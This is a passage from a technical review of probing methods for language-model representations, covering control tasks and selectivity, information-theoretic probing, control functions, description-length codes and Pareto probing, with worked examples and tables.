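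Hewitt and Liang wanted a task that only memorising can solve, and they described the same ceiling themselves, so the lookup is less damaging than it sounds. The objection is stronger against using selectivity to choose a probe, because maximising selectivity favours probes that are bad at memorising. Pimentel and colleagues asked why a probe should be penalised for memorising when knowing a language includes knowing thousands of individual words. They treat probing as estimating mutual information, for which the most accurate probe is always best.

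They therefore drew the opposite conclusion from the plural names. The MLP made that mistake more often but made fewer mistakes overall, so in their view the more selective linear probe misrepresents ELMo more often. But the MLP's overall advantage was only a tenth of a point, which is too small to be strong evidence for either conclusion.

The point about memory does not distinguish the network from the probe. A speaker who has memorised that "song" is a noun knows something about English, but a probe that has memorised it learned it from the annotators' labels, not from the network. Hewitt and Liang wanted to detect when what a probe learned from the labels is mistaken for what the network encodes.

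But selectivity doesn't detect it cleanly. A representation can make both part of speech and word identity easy to extract. A probe could then predict part of speech without using word identity, and selectivity would still be low because a control probe could memorise the random tags. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) tracked selectivity while two language models were in training. For two syntactic properties, the length of a word's dependency link and its depth in the sentence's tree, selectivity was negative throughout. Linear probes could easily extract word identity, whereas the two properties depend more on context, so the random labels were easier to predict than the real ones. Selectivity still rose steadily during training, so its trend was informative despite the misleading sign.

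Zhu and Rudzicz replied to Pimentel and colleagues later in 2020 with *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, which defended the distinction between what the representation holds and what the probe has learned. A probe's cross-entropy is the conditional entropy of the labels given the representation, plus a term for how far the probe's predictions are from the true label distribution. As Hewitt and Liang had said, a low value can therefore come from an informative representation or from a probe that has learned the task closely.

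Zhu and Rudzicz also argued that control tasks are almost equivalent to the alternative that Pimentel and colleagues proposed, which alters the representation instead of the labels. Their derivation assumes that the random labels are independent of the representation. This is false for Hewitt and Liang's task, because the label depends on the word type, which the representation usually identifies. The experimental support is also weak. Across more than 10,000 probe settings in English, French and Spanish, the two criteria's rankings of the probes had correlations of only 0.09 to 0.16, where 1 would mean the same order. Zhu and Rudzicz called this high agreement because accuracy and cross-entropy versions of a single criterion correlated no better, at 0.06 to 0.18. Belinkov's review repeats their conclusion, but with correlations this low, the two criteria would often favour different probes.

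### When control accuracy depends on the network

Hewitt and Liang assumed that only the probe can learn a control task. In *Probing via Prompting*, Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022) found a problem with this assumption when they tested a new way of probing GPT-2, a language model with 12 layers and 117 million parameters.

They gave the frozen network a sentence followed by the word in question and read its prediction for the next symbol as the label, instead of training a classifier on the vectors. The only trained part was a prefix of 200 vectors, placed before the text to steer the network towards the task. They compared this method with a linear probe and an MLP probe, on the trained GPT-2 and on a copy with random weights.

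| Network and method | Real tags (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained GPT-2, prompting | 94.28 | 74.48 | 19.80 |
| Trained GPT-2, MLP probe | 94.01 | 69.58 | 24.43 |
| Trained GPT-2, linear probe | 89.56 | 48.75 | 40.81 |
| Random GPT-2, prompting | 13.14 | 7.66 | 5.48 |
| Random GPT-2, MLP probe | 47.89 | 45.71 | 2.18 |
| Random GPT-2, linear probe | 38.84 | 35.76 | 3.08 |

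On the random network, prompting barely beat the 12.58% accuracy from always guessing the most common tag, while the MLP probe reached almost 48%. Li and colleagues concluded that prompting learns very little on its own. Yet prompting was the least selective of the three methods on the trained network by Hewitt and Liang's measure, because it got 74.48% of the random tags right.

All three methods did far worse on the random tags when the network had random weights, so control accuracy must depend on the representation as well as the probe. A trained network may make words much easier to identify, which is most of what the control task requires, even though the network doesn't contain the random tags.

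The other half of the contradiction is less certain. A prefix works through the network's own layers, and Li and colleagues themselves suggest that the noise of random weights may prevent it from learning. If so, a low score on a random network is poor evidence that prompting learns little on a trained one, where it may be able to use the whole network to memorise.

Control accuracy already varied with the representation in 2019, ranging from 65.2% to 75.7% across three representations for a single type of linear probe. Hewitt and Liang's layer comparison uses this variation. The variation is a problem only when researchers treat selectivity as a fixed trait of the probe and rank methods by it.

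### From English words to African languages

Aduah and Meyer (2025), in *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages*, built a control task for MasakhaPOS, a part-of-speech dataset of African languages. Following the original method, they gave each word one random tag, drawn according to the real tag frequencies. They used an MLP probe with only 50 hidden units and applied it to seven networks and six languages: Swahili, Igbo, Hausa, Luganda, isiXhosa and Naija Pidgin.

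Selectivity was positive at every layer for every language except Igbo. It was low in the early layers, rose through the middle ones and fell slightly at the end. At each network's best layer, it ranged from 31 to 43 points for isiXhosa but only from −0.8 to 7.6 for Igbo. Aduah and Meyer attributed Igbo's low scores to how little of the networks' training data came from its language family, Volta-Niger.

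Their own figures fit this explanation poorly. The family makes up 9.7% of the African datasets used to train the network AfroLM and none of those used to train XLM-R, but selectivity for Igbo was 3.4 with AfroLM and 6.0 with the smaller version of XLM-R. Vocabulary may matter more. IsiXhosa often packs into one word what English spreads over several, so held-out text is likely to contain many words that the probe never saw in training. The probe can't have memorised tags for those words, so control accuracy falls and selectivity rises whatever the network has learned. Comparing networks within one language avoids this problem, and such comparisons support Aduah and Meyer's main finding that adapting a network to a language usually makes part of speech easier to extract. For isiXhosa, the best-layer selectivity was 38 for the larger XLM-R and 43 for a version adapted to isiXhosa and its close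 relatives.

Aduah and Meyer could not extend the method to their other two tasks. Names of people and places often span several words, so it isn't obvious what should receive the random label, and news topics apply to whole texts. For these tasks they used untrained networks as baselines instead. Belinkov's review describes the same difficulty for properties of sentences.

### Random labels without word types

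Many recent studies cite Hewitt and Liang but drop the link between label and word type. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, describes a control task as one that assigns random labels to inputs. *Cosine Misleads* (2026) uses this kind of control for a model that answers multiple-choice questions about images, assigning each question a random letter from A to D.

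Randomising labels by example removes what the original control task was designed to test. Hewitt and Liang randomised by word type because a probe can memorise a word's label and apply it in new sentences. A probe cannot predict a label drawn separately for each new example, so control accuracy on new examples stays near chance, and selectivity is little more than accuracy minus a constant. *Tokenization and Architecture Jointly Allocate Component Roles in Time Series Transformers* (2026) reports this outcome for networks that forecast numerical series. Averaged over eight datasets, changes in selectivity from one layer to the next differed from changes in raw accuracy by at most 0.05 points.

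*From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), a study of how language models count the letters in a word, omits control tasks because its training and test data share no word types, so memorising the training words can't help a probe on the test set. Separating the words guards against memorisation more directly than measuring it with a control task and subtracting it.

But even a loose control can expose a flawed score. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) describes probes that predicted an object's colour from the internal vectors of six language models. A prediction counted as correct if the right answer was among the probe's ten most probable answers, and every probe was correct more than 88% of the time. The task has only about eight colours, so a probe could do this by listing them all without using the vector. Control probes scored about as well, which showed that all six apparent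 successes were false.

### Controlling for position in a chain of thought

The idea behind word-type controls also applies to other shortcuts. Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, adapted it to models that write step-by-step reasoning before answering. They ran LLaMA 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B on 25 tasks. For each question, they took the vector at each position in the written reasoning and copied it into a second run, in which the model had to answer immediately. They labelled the vector "recovering" if the second run gave the correct answer and "failed" if it didn't. They then trained a linear probe to predict this label from the vector.

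The score was AUROC, the probability that the probe ranks a random recovering vector above a random failed one. Guessing gives 0.5, and the probes averaged 0.836 for LLaMA and 0.796 for Qwen. But earlier positions recover the answer more often than later ones, so a probe could score well by detecting the position and predicting its usual success rate, much as a part-of-speech probe could rely on word identity.

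Mehrafarin and Konstas used two controls. The origin control gives every vector at a position the same random label, the direct counterpart of giving each word type one random tag. The within-position control shuffles the real labels among the vectors at the same position, so each position keeps its true success rate and only the link between a label and its question is lost.

| Model | Real labels | Origin control | Within-position control |
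|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.1 8B | 0.836 | 0.615 | 0.552 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.796 | 0.599 | 0.532 |

Position alone explains little of the result. The real probe beat the within-position control in all 50 combinations of model and task, though in the weakest, Qwen on causal judgement questions, the margin was 0.04. *Refit the Probe* (2026) applies a similar control to small networks trained on three artificial tasks, such as tracking nested brackets. The control swaps whole sequences of labels between inputs, so every label keeps its position. The control probes scored only as well as position alone allows, between 18% and 50% depending on the task, while the real probes scored at least 93%.

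The origin control measures how well a probe can extract the position, while the within-position control measures how much the position helps with the real labels. For part of speech, the equivalent of the within-position control would shuffle the real tags among the tokens of each word type. "Record" would keep its three noun tags and one verb tag, but they would be randomly reassigned among its tokens. A probe could still learn that "record" is usually a noun, so subtracting the control score from the real score would leave roughly what the real probe gains from context. "Record" would also remain ambiguous, which would address one of Pimentel and colleagues' objections to the original task.

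## 2020: probing as an estimate of mutual information

Pimentel and colleagues' objections to control tasks come from a broader argument they presented at the ACL conference in July 2020. They argued that if the purpose of probing is to find out how much information a representation holds about a property, researchers should use the best-performing probe they can train, whatever its size. The same reasoning led them to the more awkward conclusion that BERT's vectors, like those of almost any other contextual network, hold exactly as much information about syntax as the sentence itself.

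### Why the best probe gives the best estimate

The argument rests on the lower bound that a probe's cross-entropy gives on the mutual information I(T; R). Let p(t | r) be the true probability of a tag given a vector, and q(t | r) the probe's. The cross-entropy, written H_q(T | R), then splits into two parts:

H_q(T | R) = E[−log₂ q(t | r)]

= E[−log₂ p(t | r)] + E[log₂ (p(t | r) / q(t | r))]

= H(T | R) + KL

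E stands for the average over tokens. KL, the excess over the conditional entropy, is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the true probabilities and the probe's, averaged over the representations. It is never negative, and it is zero only if the two sets of probabilities match. Since I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R), it follows that

I(T; R) = H(T) − H_q(T | R) + KL ≥ H(T) − H_q(T | R)

The lower bound on the right is therefore less than the mutual information by exactly KL, the estimation error. In the toy corpus, Probe A's probabilities for each word type are correct, so its KL is zero and its bound equals the mutual information, 0.59 bits. Probe C receives the same word types but is overconfident about "record", so its KL is 0.44 bits and its bound is only 0.16 bits.

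Pimentel and colleagues sum this up as "bigger probes are better", but by this argument the best probe is the one with the lowest cross-entropy on held-out text, which need not be the biggest. A large probe that overfits its training data has a high KL divergence and gives a loose bound.

They also rejected Hewitt and Liang's question of whether a high score means that the representation encodes the property or that the probe has learned the task. They saw no difference, because the score of a probe that has learned the task perfectly is the mutual information. Zhu and Rudzicz's objection that a low cross-entropy can come from either fails when the representation stays the same, because the mutual information is then the same for every probe and the probe with the lowest cross-entropy also has the lowest KL divergence. The objection holds when comparing two representations, because a lower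 cross-entropy for one of them could have either cause.

### The data-processing argument

BERT computes its vectors from the sentence S alone, so by the data-processing inequality they cannot contain more information about the tags than S does.

To show that they cannot hold less either, Pimentel and colleagues assume that every contextual vector is unique: two tokens in different sentences, or at different positions in one sentence, never receive the same vector. Then there is an inverse function, BERT⁻¹, that recovers the sentence from its vectors. Applying the inequality twice gives

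I(T; S) ≥ I(T; BERT(S)) ≥ I(T; BERT⁻¹(BERT(S))) = I(T; S)

The first and last terms are the same quantity, so all the terms are equal. The result also applies to the usual probe, which takes a single vector as input, because under the assumption even one vector identifies its sentence and its position.

The assumption is plausible but not certain. Pimentel and colleagues point out that there are only countably many sentences and uncountably many vectors, and that vectors drawn at random from a continuous distribution would never coincide. But BERT's vectors aren't random, and a computer can store only finitely many different vectors, a complication they set aside.

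*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini et al., 2025) supports the assumption for a different kind of network, decoder-only transformers such as GPT-2 and Llama, in which a word's vector depends only on that word and the words before it. The paper proves that if the starting weights are random, two different prompts have different vectors at their last token with probability one, and that this remains true after any finite number of training steps. The proof treats the squared distance between the two vectors as a function of the network's weights. This function is real-analytic, a strong form of smoothness, so it is either zero for all weights or zero only on a set of weights with no volume. The paper shows how to construct weights that give the two prompts different vectors, which rules out the first possibility.

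They also compared the last-token vectors of 100,000 prompts, about five billion pairs, and found no two identical in any model or layer. Rounding the weights to 8 or 4 bits did not produce any matches either.

The proof doesn't cover BERT, which uses context on both sides of a word. For a word in the middle of a sentence, it shows only that a decoder-only network's vector holds all the information in the text up to that point. The vector holds no information from the rest of the sentence. For example, "love" gets the same vector in "love is blind" as in "love can hurt", because the sentences differ only after that word.

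### Why the comparison becomes empty

The argument holds regardless of what the network learned. If BERT and ELMo both produce unique vectors, they hold the same amount of information about parts of speech, and so do BERT's first and last layers. The proof by Nikolaou and colleagues also applies to networks with random weights, so training does not increase the mutual information in the networks the proof covers. Probing studies had compared representations to find which contains more syntax, but under this definition the answer is known in advance.

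Hewitt and colleagues give two examples of why mutual information can be a poor measure of usefulness. A representation that assigns every sentence its own integer has the same mutual information with any property as BERT's representation, although the integer would be useless in practice. An encrypted document has the same mutual information with its topic as the readable version, because the definition allows unlimited computation, including enough to break the encryption.

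The differences that make each vector unique can also be very small. In the first layer of Llama 3.1 8B, the closest two vectors that Nikolaou and colleagues found were 0.001 apart. That difference is enough to tell the prompts apart in principle, but a probe trained on a few thousand labelled examples may not be able to use it.

Pimentel and colleagues concluded that, under their definition, looking for syntax in contextual vectors is "nonsensical". Hewitt and colleagues accepted the mathematics but concluded that probing should not estimate mutual information, so they measured usable information instead. Their conclusion is more convincing. Researchers had good reasons to think that BERT's vectors were more helpful than an arbitrary numbering of sentences, and mutual information cannot distinguish the two, so it does not measure how helpful they are.

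Recent work often cites a milder form of the argument. *Excess Separability* (2026), which uses probes to detect whether a language model saw benchmark questions in training, interprets it as showing that a sufficiently expressive probe can recover any property computable from the input, so accuracy is not very informative without a baseline. The advice to use a baseline is sound, but the original argument also applies to scores that have one.

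### Control functions and the gain

Pimentel and colleagues agreed that a probe's score needs a baseline. They created one by changing the representation R rather than randomising the labels, as a control task does. A control function c removes some of the information in R, and the drop in mutual information with the labels measures how much the removed information contributed.

Their control functions remove the context. If every vector is unique, some function id maps each vector to its word type, and a lookup e can then replace the word type with a non-contextual embedding, so that c(R) = e(id(R)). (In an experiment nobody has to compute id, because the researchers already know the word.) By the data-processing inequality,

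I(T; R) ≥ I(T; W) ≥ I(T; c(R))

where W is the word type. A contextual representation therefore never holds less information about the tag than a non-contextual one. The difference is the gain:

G = I(T; R) − I(T; c(R)) = H(T | c(R)) − H(T | R)

The gain is equal to a conditional mutual information, the information that R provides about T once c(R) is known:

I(T; R | c(R)) = H(T | c(R)) − H(T | R, c(R))

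= H(T | c(R)) − H(T | R) = G

The second line follows because c(R) is a function of R, so knowing both leaves the same uncertainty as knowing R alone. In the toy corpus, the word type leaves 0.406 bits of uncertainty and the ideal contextual vector leaves none, so the gain is 0.406 bits.

When the vectors are unique, I(T; R) equals I(T; S), and the gain over the word type becomes I(T; S | W), the information about T that the sentence adds to the word. This quantity depends on the language, not the representation. Pimentel and colleagues accept that a perfect probe would therefore show how much context matters for English parts of speech but reveal nothing about BERT.

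Real probes are not perfect. To estimate the gain, researchers train one probe on R and another on c(R), and subtract:

estimated gain = H_q₂(T | c(R)) − H_q₁(T | R)

Hewitt and colleagues note that this procedure is identical to baselined probing, even though the quantity it estimates is conditional. Each cross-entropy exceeds the corresponding conditional entropy by its own KL term, so

G = estimated gain + KL₁ − KL₂

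where KL₁ is the error of the probe on R and KL₂ the error of the probe on c(R). The true gain therefore lies between the estimate minus KL₂ and the estimate plus KL₁, but calculating either limit would require the true probabilities. A single probe's score has a known direction of error, since it can only understate the mutual information. The difference between two such scores can be too high or too low. Improving the probe on BERT raises the estimate, and improving the probe on the baseline lowers it, so the advice to use the best probe applies equally to both.

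### Eleven languages

Pimentel and colleagues estimated the gain for multilingual BERT, using annotated corpora from Universal Dependencies in eleven languages, including Basque, Korean, Tamil and Urdu. The main control was fastText. For each language and input, they trained 50 MLP probes with random settings, such as the number of layers and the hidden size. They chose the probe with the lowest cross-entropy on validation data and reported its cross-entropy on the test data. For dependency labelling, the probe received the word's vector joined to its head's vector.

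The table gives the bits of uncertainty that remain with each input. Its rows are ordered by the number of training tokens for part of speech. Because the columns are rounded, some gains differ by 0.01 from the difference between them.

| Language | Training tokens | Part of speech: BERT | fastText | Gain | Dependency: BERT | fastText | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Czech | 1,173,281 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.02 | 0.42 | 0.59 | 0.17 |
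| Korean | 295,899 | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.27 | 0.40 | 0.76 | 0.36 |
| English | 203,762 | 0.23 | 0.39 | 0.16 | 0.45 | 1.00 | 0.55 |
| Finnish | 162,584 | 0.25 | 0.19 | −0.06 | 0.62 | 0.72 | 0.10 |
| Urdu | 108,674 | 0.32 | 0.41 | 0.09 | 0.63 | 0.93 | 0.30 |
| Indonesian | 97,495 | 0.38 | 0.35 | −0.03 | 0.77 | 1.13 | 0.36 |
| Basque | 72,869 | 0.36 | 0.29 | −0.06 | 0.62 | 0.75 | 0.13 |
| Turkish | 37,769 | 0.36 | 0.23 | −0.13 | 1.12 | 1.17 | 0.05 |
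| Tamil | 6,329 | 0.58 | 0.47 | −0.11 | 1.17 | 1.23 | 0.06 |
| Telugu | 5,082 | 0.42 | 0.42 | −0.00 | 1.09 | 1.31 | 0.23 |
| Marathi | 2,997 | 0.76 | 0.90 | 0.14 | 1.39 | 1.65 | 0.26 |

The entropy of English part-of-speech tags is 3.61 bits. Given fastText vectors, 0.39 bits of uncertainty remain, and given BERT vectors, 0.23 bits remain. BERT beats fastText on part of speech in only five of the eleven languages: Czech, Korean, English, Urdu and Marathi. On dependency labels, BERT does better in all eleven, and its largest gain is 0.55 bits, or about 12%, in English. Pimentel and colleagues concluded that multilingual BERT encodes little more about syntax than a simple baseline, and that part of speech is a poor test of contextual vectors because few words are ambiguous.

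The percentages understate BERT's contribution. The 12% is a share of the total uncertainty about English dependency labels, 4.48 bits, and fastText alone removes most of that. BERT removes 55% of the 1.00 bit that fastText leaves. On English parts of speech, it removes about 41% of what fastText leaves. These shares are a fairer measure of what BERT adds, because context can only reduce the uncertainty that remains once the word type is known.

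The negative gains must be estimation errors, because the true gain cannot be negative. In Turkish, the BERT probe's KL must be at least 0.13 bits higher than the fastText probe's. Pimentel and colleagues attribute the errors to limited training data, and the table broadly supports this explanation. The estimate is positive for four of the five largest part-of-speech corpora but for only one of the six smallest, Marathi, whose test set has just 412 tokens.

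Positive gains can also be wrong. As a second control, Pimentel and colleagues gave every word type its own random embedding, which the probe adjusted during training. This embedding identifies the word, much as fastText does, so BERT's true gain over each control should be about the same. In English, however, the estimated gain was 0.41 bits over the trained embeddings and 0.16 over fastText. With the trained embeddings, as with Zhang and Bowman's random ones, what the probe learns about one word doesn't carry over to words missing from its training data.

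The gain over word identity cannot exceed the uncertainty about the tag that remains once the word type is known. Pimentel and colleagues estimated this uncertainty at 0.14 bits for Korean by counting tags in the corpus, but the estimated gain was 0.27 bits over fastText and 0.82 bits over the trained embeddings. Counting underestimates the uncertainty when many words are rare, so the true limit may be higher than 0.14 bits, but it is hard to explain a gain of 0.82 bits that way.

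The KL terms therefore made up much of what the experiment measured. If two representations identify the same words or sentences, their mutual information with the tag is equal, and any difference in their probes' cross-entropy comes from how well the probes learned. Under the theory, this difference is error, but it is close to what most researchers wanted to know, namely how easily a probe can get the property from the vector.

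### When control tasks and control functions agree

The near-equivalence that Zhu and Rudzicz claimed for control tasks and control functions, at EMNLP in November 2020, comes from comparing the errors of the two methods. The comparison requires both to use cross-entropy, although Hewitt and Liang measure selectivity in accuracy. Let T′ be the random label in a control task. The cross-entropy version of selectivity is then

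H_q(T′ | R) − H_q(T | R) = I(T; R) + KL′ − KL + a constant

where KL′ is the probe's error on the control task and KL its error on the real one. The estimated gain from a control function has the same form: the true gain, plus the error on the control, minus the error on the real task. If the control function is perfectly random, c(R) carries no information about the tag, so the true gain is simply I(T; R). Both methods then estimate the same quantity, and their errors differ only by terms that depend on the randomisation and on the overall frequencies of the labels.

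Besides the use of cross-entropy, this result requires that the random labels be independent of the representation, that the altered representation be independent of the real labels, and that the probes have the same settings, so that they fit the real task equally well under both methods.

Neither original method meets the independence requirement. Hewitt and Liang's random labels and Pimentel and colleagues' control functions both depend on the word type, and in English, fastText removes almost 90% of the uncertainty about parts of speech. Making these control functions perfectly random would defeat their purpose, which is to separate what context contributes from what the word contributes.

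Zhu and Rudzicz also use the gain to choose probes, with the same settings for the real task and the control. A probe chosen for its large gain could do badly on the baseline. Pimentel and colleagues had chosen the best probe for each input separately and used the gain only to compare the inputs.

In their experiments on multilingual BERT, Zhu and Rudzicz found that the two criteria led to similar rules of thumb. Both favoured a small weight decay and, with no weight decay, one hidden layer of 40 to 80 units over a linear probe or a much larger MLP. The criteria agreed only on such broad trends, as their rankings of individual probes were weakly correlated.

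### Limited data and ease of extraction

The theorem compares representations as if the probe had unlimited data and computation. Pimentel and Cotterell, two members of the original team, later described this as a shortcoming. In *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (2021), they wrote that with unlimited data there would be no point in using a pretrained network, and proposed a measure that depends on the number of labelled examples.

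They call this measure Bayesian mutual information. A learner starts with no knowledge of how the vectors relate to the tags, sees N labelled examples, and then predicts the tags of new tokens. The measure is the cross-entropy of its predictions without the vectors minus the cross-entropy with them. It is zero when N is zero, and it approaches the ordinary mutual information as N grows, provided the learner can express the true probabilities. In between, it can be negative if the learner draws false conclusions from a few examples. The data-processing inequality doesn't hold for this measure, so a network's computation can increase the information available to the learner.

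Pimentel and Cotterell plotted the measure against the number of examples in English, Basque, Marathi and Turkish, using MLP and linear probes to approximate the learner. Random word embeddings needed far more data than fastText, though with enough data their curves slowly approached fastText's. On English dependency labels, the contextual vectors of BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT made predictions worse when examples were scarce, while fastText improved them. With more data, the contextual vectors overtook fastText. Which representation is more informative therefore depends on how much labelled data the probe has, which ordinary mutual information does not take into account.

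Pimentel and colleagues had already called for a measure of this kind in the conclusion of their 2020 paper, where they urged researchers to focus on ease of extraction instead of the size of the probe or the amount of information. They did not define ease of extraction, and warned that counting a probe's layers would not be enough, since an MLP with a single hidden layer can approximate any continuous function if it has enough units. They knew of no attempt at a definition, except possibly the theory of usable information, which appeared the same year.

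## 2020: measuring how easily information can be extracted

Two papers from 2020 defined ease of extraction. Voita and Titov counted the bits needed to send a property's labels to someone who already has the representations, including the bits needed to learn how the labels relate to the representations. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, by Xu, Zhao and colleagues, fixed a set of allowed predictors and measured how much the best of them reduces uncertainty about the labels. Both measures can differ between representations that have the same mutual information with a property.

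### Sending the labels in as few bits as possible

Description length is based on an imaginary transmission. Alice and Bob both have the representations of n tokens, but only Alice has the labels, and she must send them to Bob. If they already shared a trained probe, the message length would be n times the probe's cross-entropy, to within one bit.

Bob doesn't have the trained probe, so Alice's message must also convey what the probe has learned. Without a probe, Alice would need log₂ K bits per token for K possible labels, or about 5.2 million bits for the 950,028 training tokens and 45 tags of the Penn Treebank. Voita and Titov compared two ways of using fewer bits.

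The variational code sends the probe's weights along with the labels.

1. Alice and Bob agree on the probe's architecture and on a prior α, a probability distribution over the weights before training.
2. Alice trains a probe that learns a distribution β over its weights, so that each weight has a mean and a range of uncertainty.
3. She sends the weights at a cost equal to the Kullback-Leibler divergence between β and α.
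4. She sends the labels at a cost equal to the probe's total cross-entropy, averaged over β.

The description length is the sum of the two costs, and training minimises that sum:

L = KL(β ‖ α) + E[−Σ log₂ p(yᵢ | xᵢ)]

Here xᵢ is the representation of token i, yᵢ is its label, and E is the average over weights drawn from β.

More precise weights take more bits to send. Suppose the prior for one weight is a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A weight with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.1 takes 3.3 bits, the same weight with standard deviation 0.5 takes 1.2 bits, and a weight that training leaves at the prior takes none. Extra precision shortens the total code only if it saves more bits on the labels than it adds for the weights. Voita and Titov used a prior that favours weights of zero, so training also removed hidden units that saved fewer bits than they took to send.

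The online code, also known as the prequential code, never sends the weights.

1. Alice and Bob agree on the architecture, the random starting weights and the training procedure, and divide the tokens into blocks.
2. Alice sends the labels of the first block at log₂ K bits each.
3. Both train a probe on all the labels sent so far. They follow the same procedure, so their probes are identical.
4. Alice uses this probe to send the next block, and they repeat steps 3 and 4 until Bob has every label.

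Voita and Titov ended their blocks at 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.4% and so on up to 25%, 50% and 100% of the data. A probe that learns quickly gives a short code, because it already predicts well in the early blocks.

### A small online code

As an example, we use eight tokens: "song", "sing", "music", "hear" and then the same four again. "Song" and "music" are always nouns here, and "sing" and "hear" are always verbs. We compare two inputs to the probe, each of which fully determines the tag. The first has one value for all nouns and another for all verbs, while the second has a different value for each word. If an input value has occurred n times so far, k of them with a given tag, the probe gives that tag a probability of (k + 1) / (n + 2).

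| Block | One value per class: probability of correct tag | Bits | One value per word: probability of correct tag | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| song, sing | 1/2 | 2.00 | 1/2 | 2.00 |
| music, hear | 2/3 | 1.17 | 1/2 | 2.00 |
| all four again | 3/4 | 1.66 | 2/3 | 2.34 |
| Total | | 4.83 | | 6.34 |

After training on all eight tokens, the probe tags every token correctly from either input, and each input has 1 bit of mutual information with the tag. The second code is still 1.5 bits longer because training on "song" as a noun doesn't help the probe tag "music".

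The online code has no separate part for the model. Voita and Titov estimated the model's share of the code length by subtracting the total cross-entropy of the final probe, trained on all the data, from the online code length. In *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) point out that this is a heuristic, since every bit of the online code is used to send labels. They proved that the expected difference is at least the description length of the trained weights when the network fits its training labels almost perfectly. The proof doesn't cover cases where a linear probe can't fit its training labels that well, which are common.

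### Real tags and random tags

Voita and Titov tested both codes on Hewitt and Liang's control task, in which each word type has a random tag. They used an MLP probe with two hidden layers of 1,000 units, one of the probes that had been good at memorising. The table gives code lengths in thousands of bits.

| ELMo layer | Variational: real tags | Random tags | Online: real tags | Random tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
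| Non-contextual | 163 | 267 | 173 | 302 |
| First contextual | 85 | 470 | 96 | 515 |
| Second contextual | 103 | 612 | 115 | 717 |

On the non-contextual layer, the probe was more accurate on the random tags than on the real ones, but the code for the random tags was 1.6 to 1.75 times as long. On the contextual layers, it was five to six times as long. Voita and Titov describe the code for the random tags as at least twice as long, but this is true only of the contextual layers.

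This is because each word's random tag is independent of all the others, so Alice has to encode it separately however good her probe is, whereas real tags follow patterns that many words share. The variational probes also ended up much larger for the random tags. Between 214 and 308 units remained in the first hidden layer and between 137 and 481 in the second, compared with 33 to 75 and 35 to 49 for the real tags.

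Description length was also more stable than accuracy. Voita and Titov tried ten probe settings on the non-contextual layer. The probe was more accurate on the random tags in eight of them, but the real tags had the shorter code in all ten. They call accuracy "wrong" in those eight settings, which is too strong, because accuracy and code length measure different things here, and ambiguous words lower accuracy only on the real tags.

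Changing the random seed could reverse which of ELMo's two contextual layers had the higher accuracy, but the code for part of speech was consistently shorter for the first layer. Selectivity had favoured the second. A short code, like high accuracy, may depend heavily on word identity.

Voita and Titov also compared ELMo with a copy that kept its trained non-contextual vectors but had random weights above them. On a larger part-of-speech dataset, accuracies at the first contextual layer were close (97.8% for the trained network and 95.7% for the random one), but the online codes were 192,000 and 294,000 bits. The gap in code length was wider for labelling phrases, with 570,000 bits for the trained network and 1,081,000 for the random one. On coreference, which asks whether two expressions refer to the same thing, the trained network's variational code for the second layer was slightly longer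 than the random one's (56,800 against 54,300 bits).

The random network's code for part of speech was still far shorter than the 462,000 bits for the non-contextual vectors. Because a network can yield a short code without training, description length needs a baseline as much as accuracy does.

Researchers still use the method. *Gender Encoding Patterns in Pretrained Language Model Representations* (2025) adopted it because the results of ordinary probes depend heavily on their settings. *Preliminary Insights in Chronos Frequency Data Understanding and Reconstruction* (2026) applied the online code to a network that forecasts numerical series and used a control task as a check.

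### How the ranking depends on the amount of data

Description length depends on how many labels Alice sends. *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors* (Whitney, Song and colleagues, 2020) explained this by plotting a probe's loss on new examples against the number of training examples. The loss of a probe trained on n examples is one point on this curve, and the online code length is the area under the curve up to n. Mutual information depends on the level the curve approaches as n grows, provided the probe can express the true probabilities.

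Their example compares two representations of a string of d random bits. The label is 1 if an odd number of the bits at a secret set of positions are 1, and 0 otherwise. One representation is the raw string. The other is a one-bit copy of the label that is occasionally flipped at random.

With d = 100 and a flip rate of 10%, encoding each label using the noisy label takes 0.469 bits, the entropy of an event with a probability of 10%, and more data doesn't lower that figure. With the raw string, a learner that solves the equations for the secret positions needs 1 bit for each example that is independent of the earlier ones. After 100 independent examples it needs no more bits, so the total stays at 100 bits however many labels follow.

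| Labels sent | Noisy label (bits) | Raw string (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 23 | 50 |
| 150 | 70 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 469 | 100 |

The noisy label has the shorter description length up to about 213 examples, after which the raw string does. The raw string becomes more accurate earlier, soon after the 100th example. Someone who compares the representations on a small dataset could therefore pick the one that does worse in practice.

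Whitney and colleagues proposed that researchers first choose a tolerance, the loss at which the task counts as solved. Surplus description length adds up only the loss above that tolerance, and sample complexity is the number of examples needed to reach it. With a tolerance of 0.1 bits, the raw string has a surplus description length of about 90 bits and a sample complexity of slightly more than 100 examples. A probe trained on the noisy label never reaches the tolerance, so both measures are infinite.

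The original surplus description length subtracts the lowest achievable loss, which researchers usually don't know. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) replaces it with the trained model's loss on test data. This makes the measure computable, but also makes it depend on the dataset again.

### Plotting accuracy against complexity

Description length combines the quality of a probe's predictions and the complexity of the probe into one number. In *Pareto Probing*, Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues (2020) kept the two separate. They trained many probes on each representation and plotted accuracy against complexity, which they measured by the size of the weights or by how many shuffled labels the probe could memorise in training. The probes that no other probe beat on both accuracy and complexity form the Pareto frontier, and the area under it gives a single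 score for the representation.

If only simplicity counted, the best representation would be a one-hot vector, which has a separate position for every word type and no context. BERT did badly on part-of-speech tagging even when accuracy also counted. In Basque, Finnish and Turkish, fastText and one-hot vectors beat it at every level of complexity, measured by the size of a linear probe's weights. The researchers attributed this to the task, since looking up each word in the training data gave 83% to 87% accuracy in four of the five languages.

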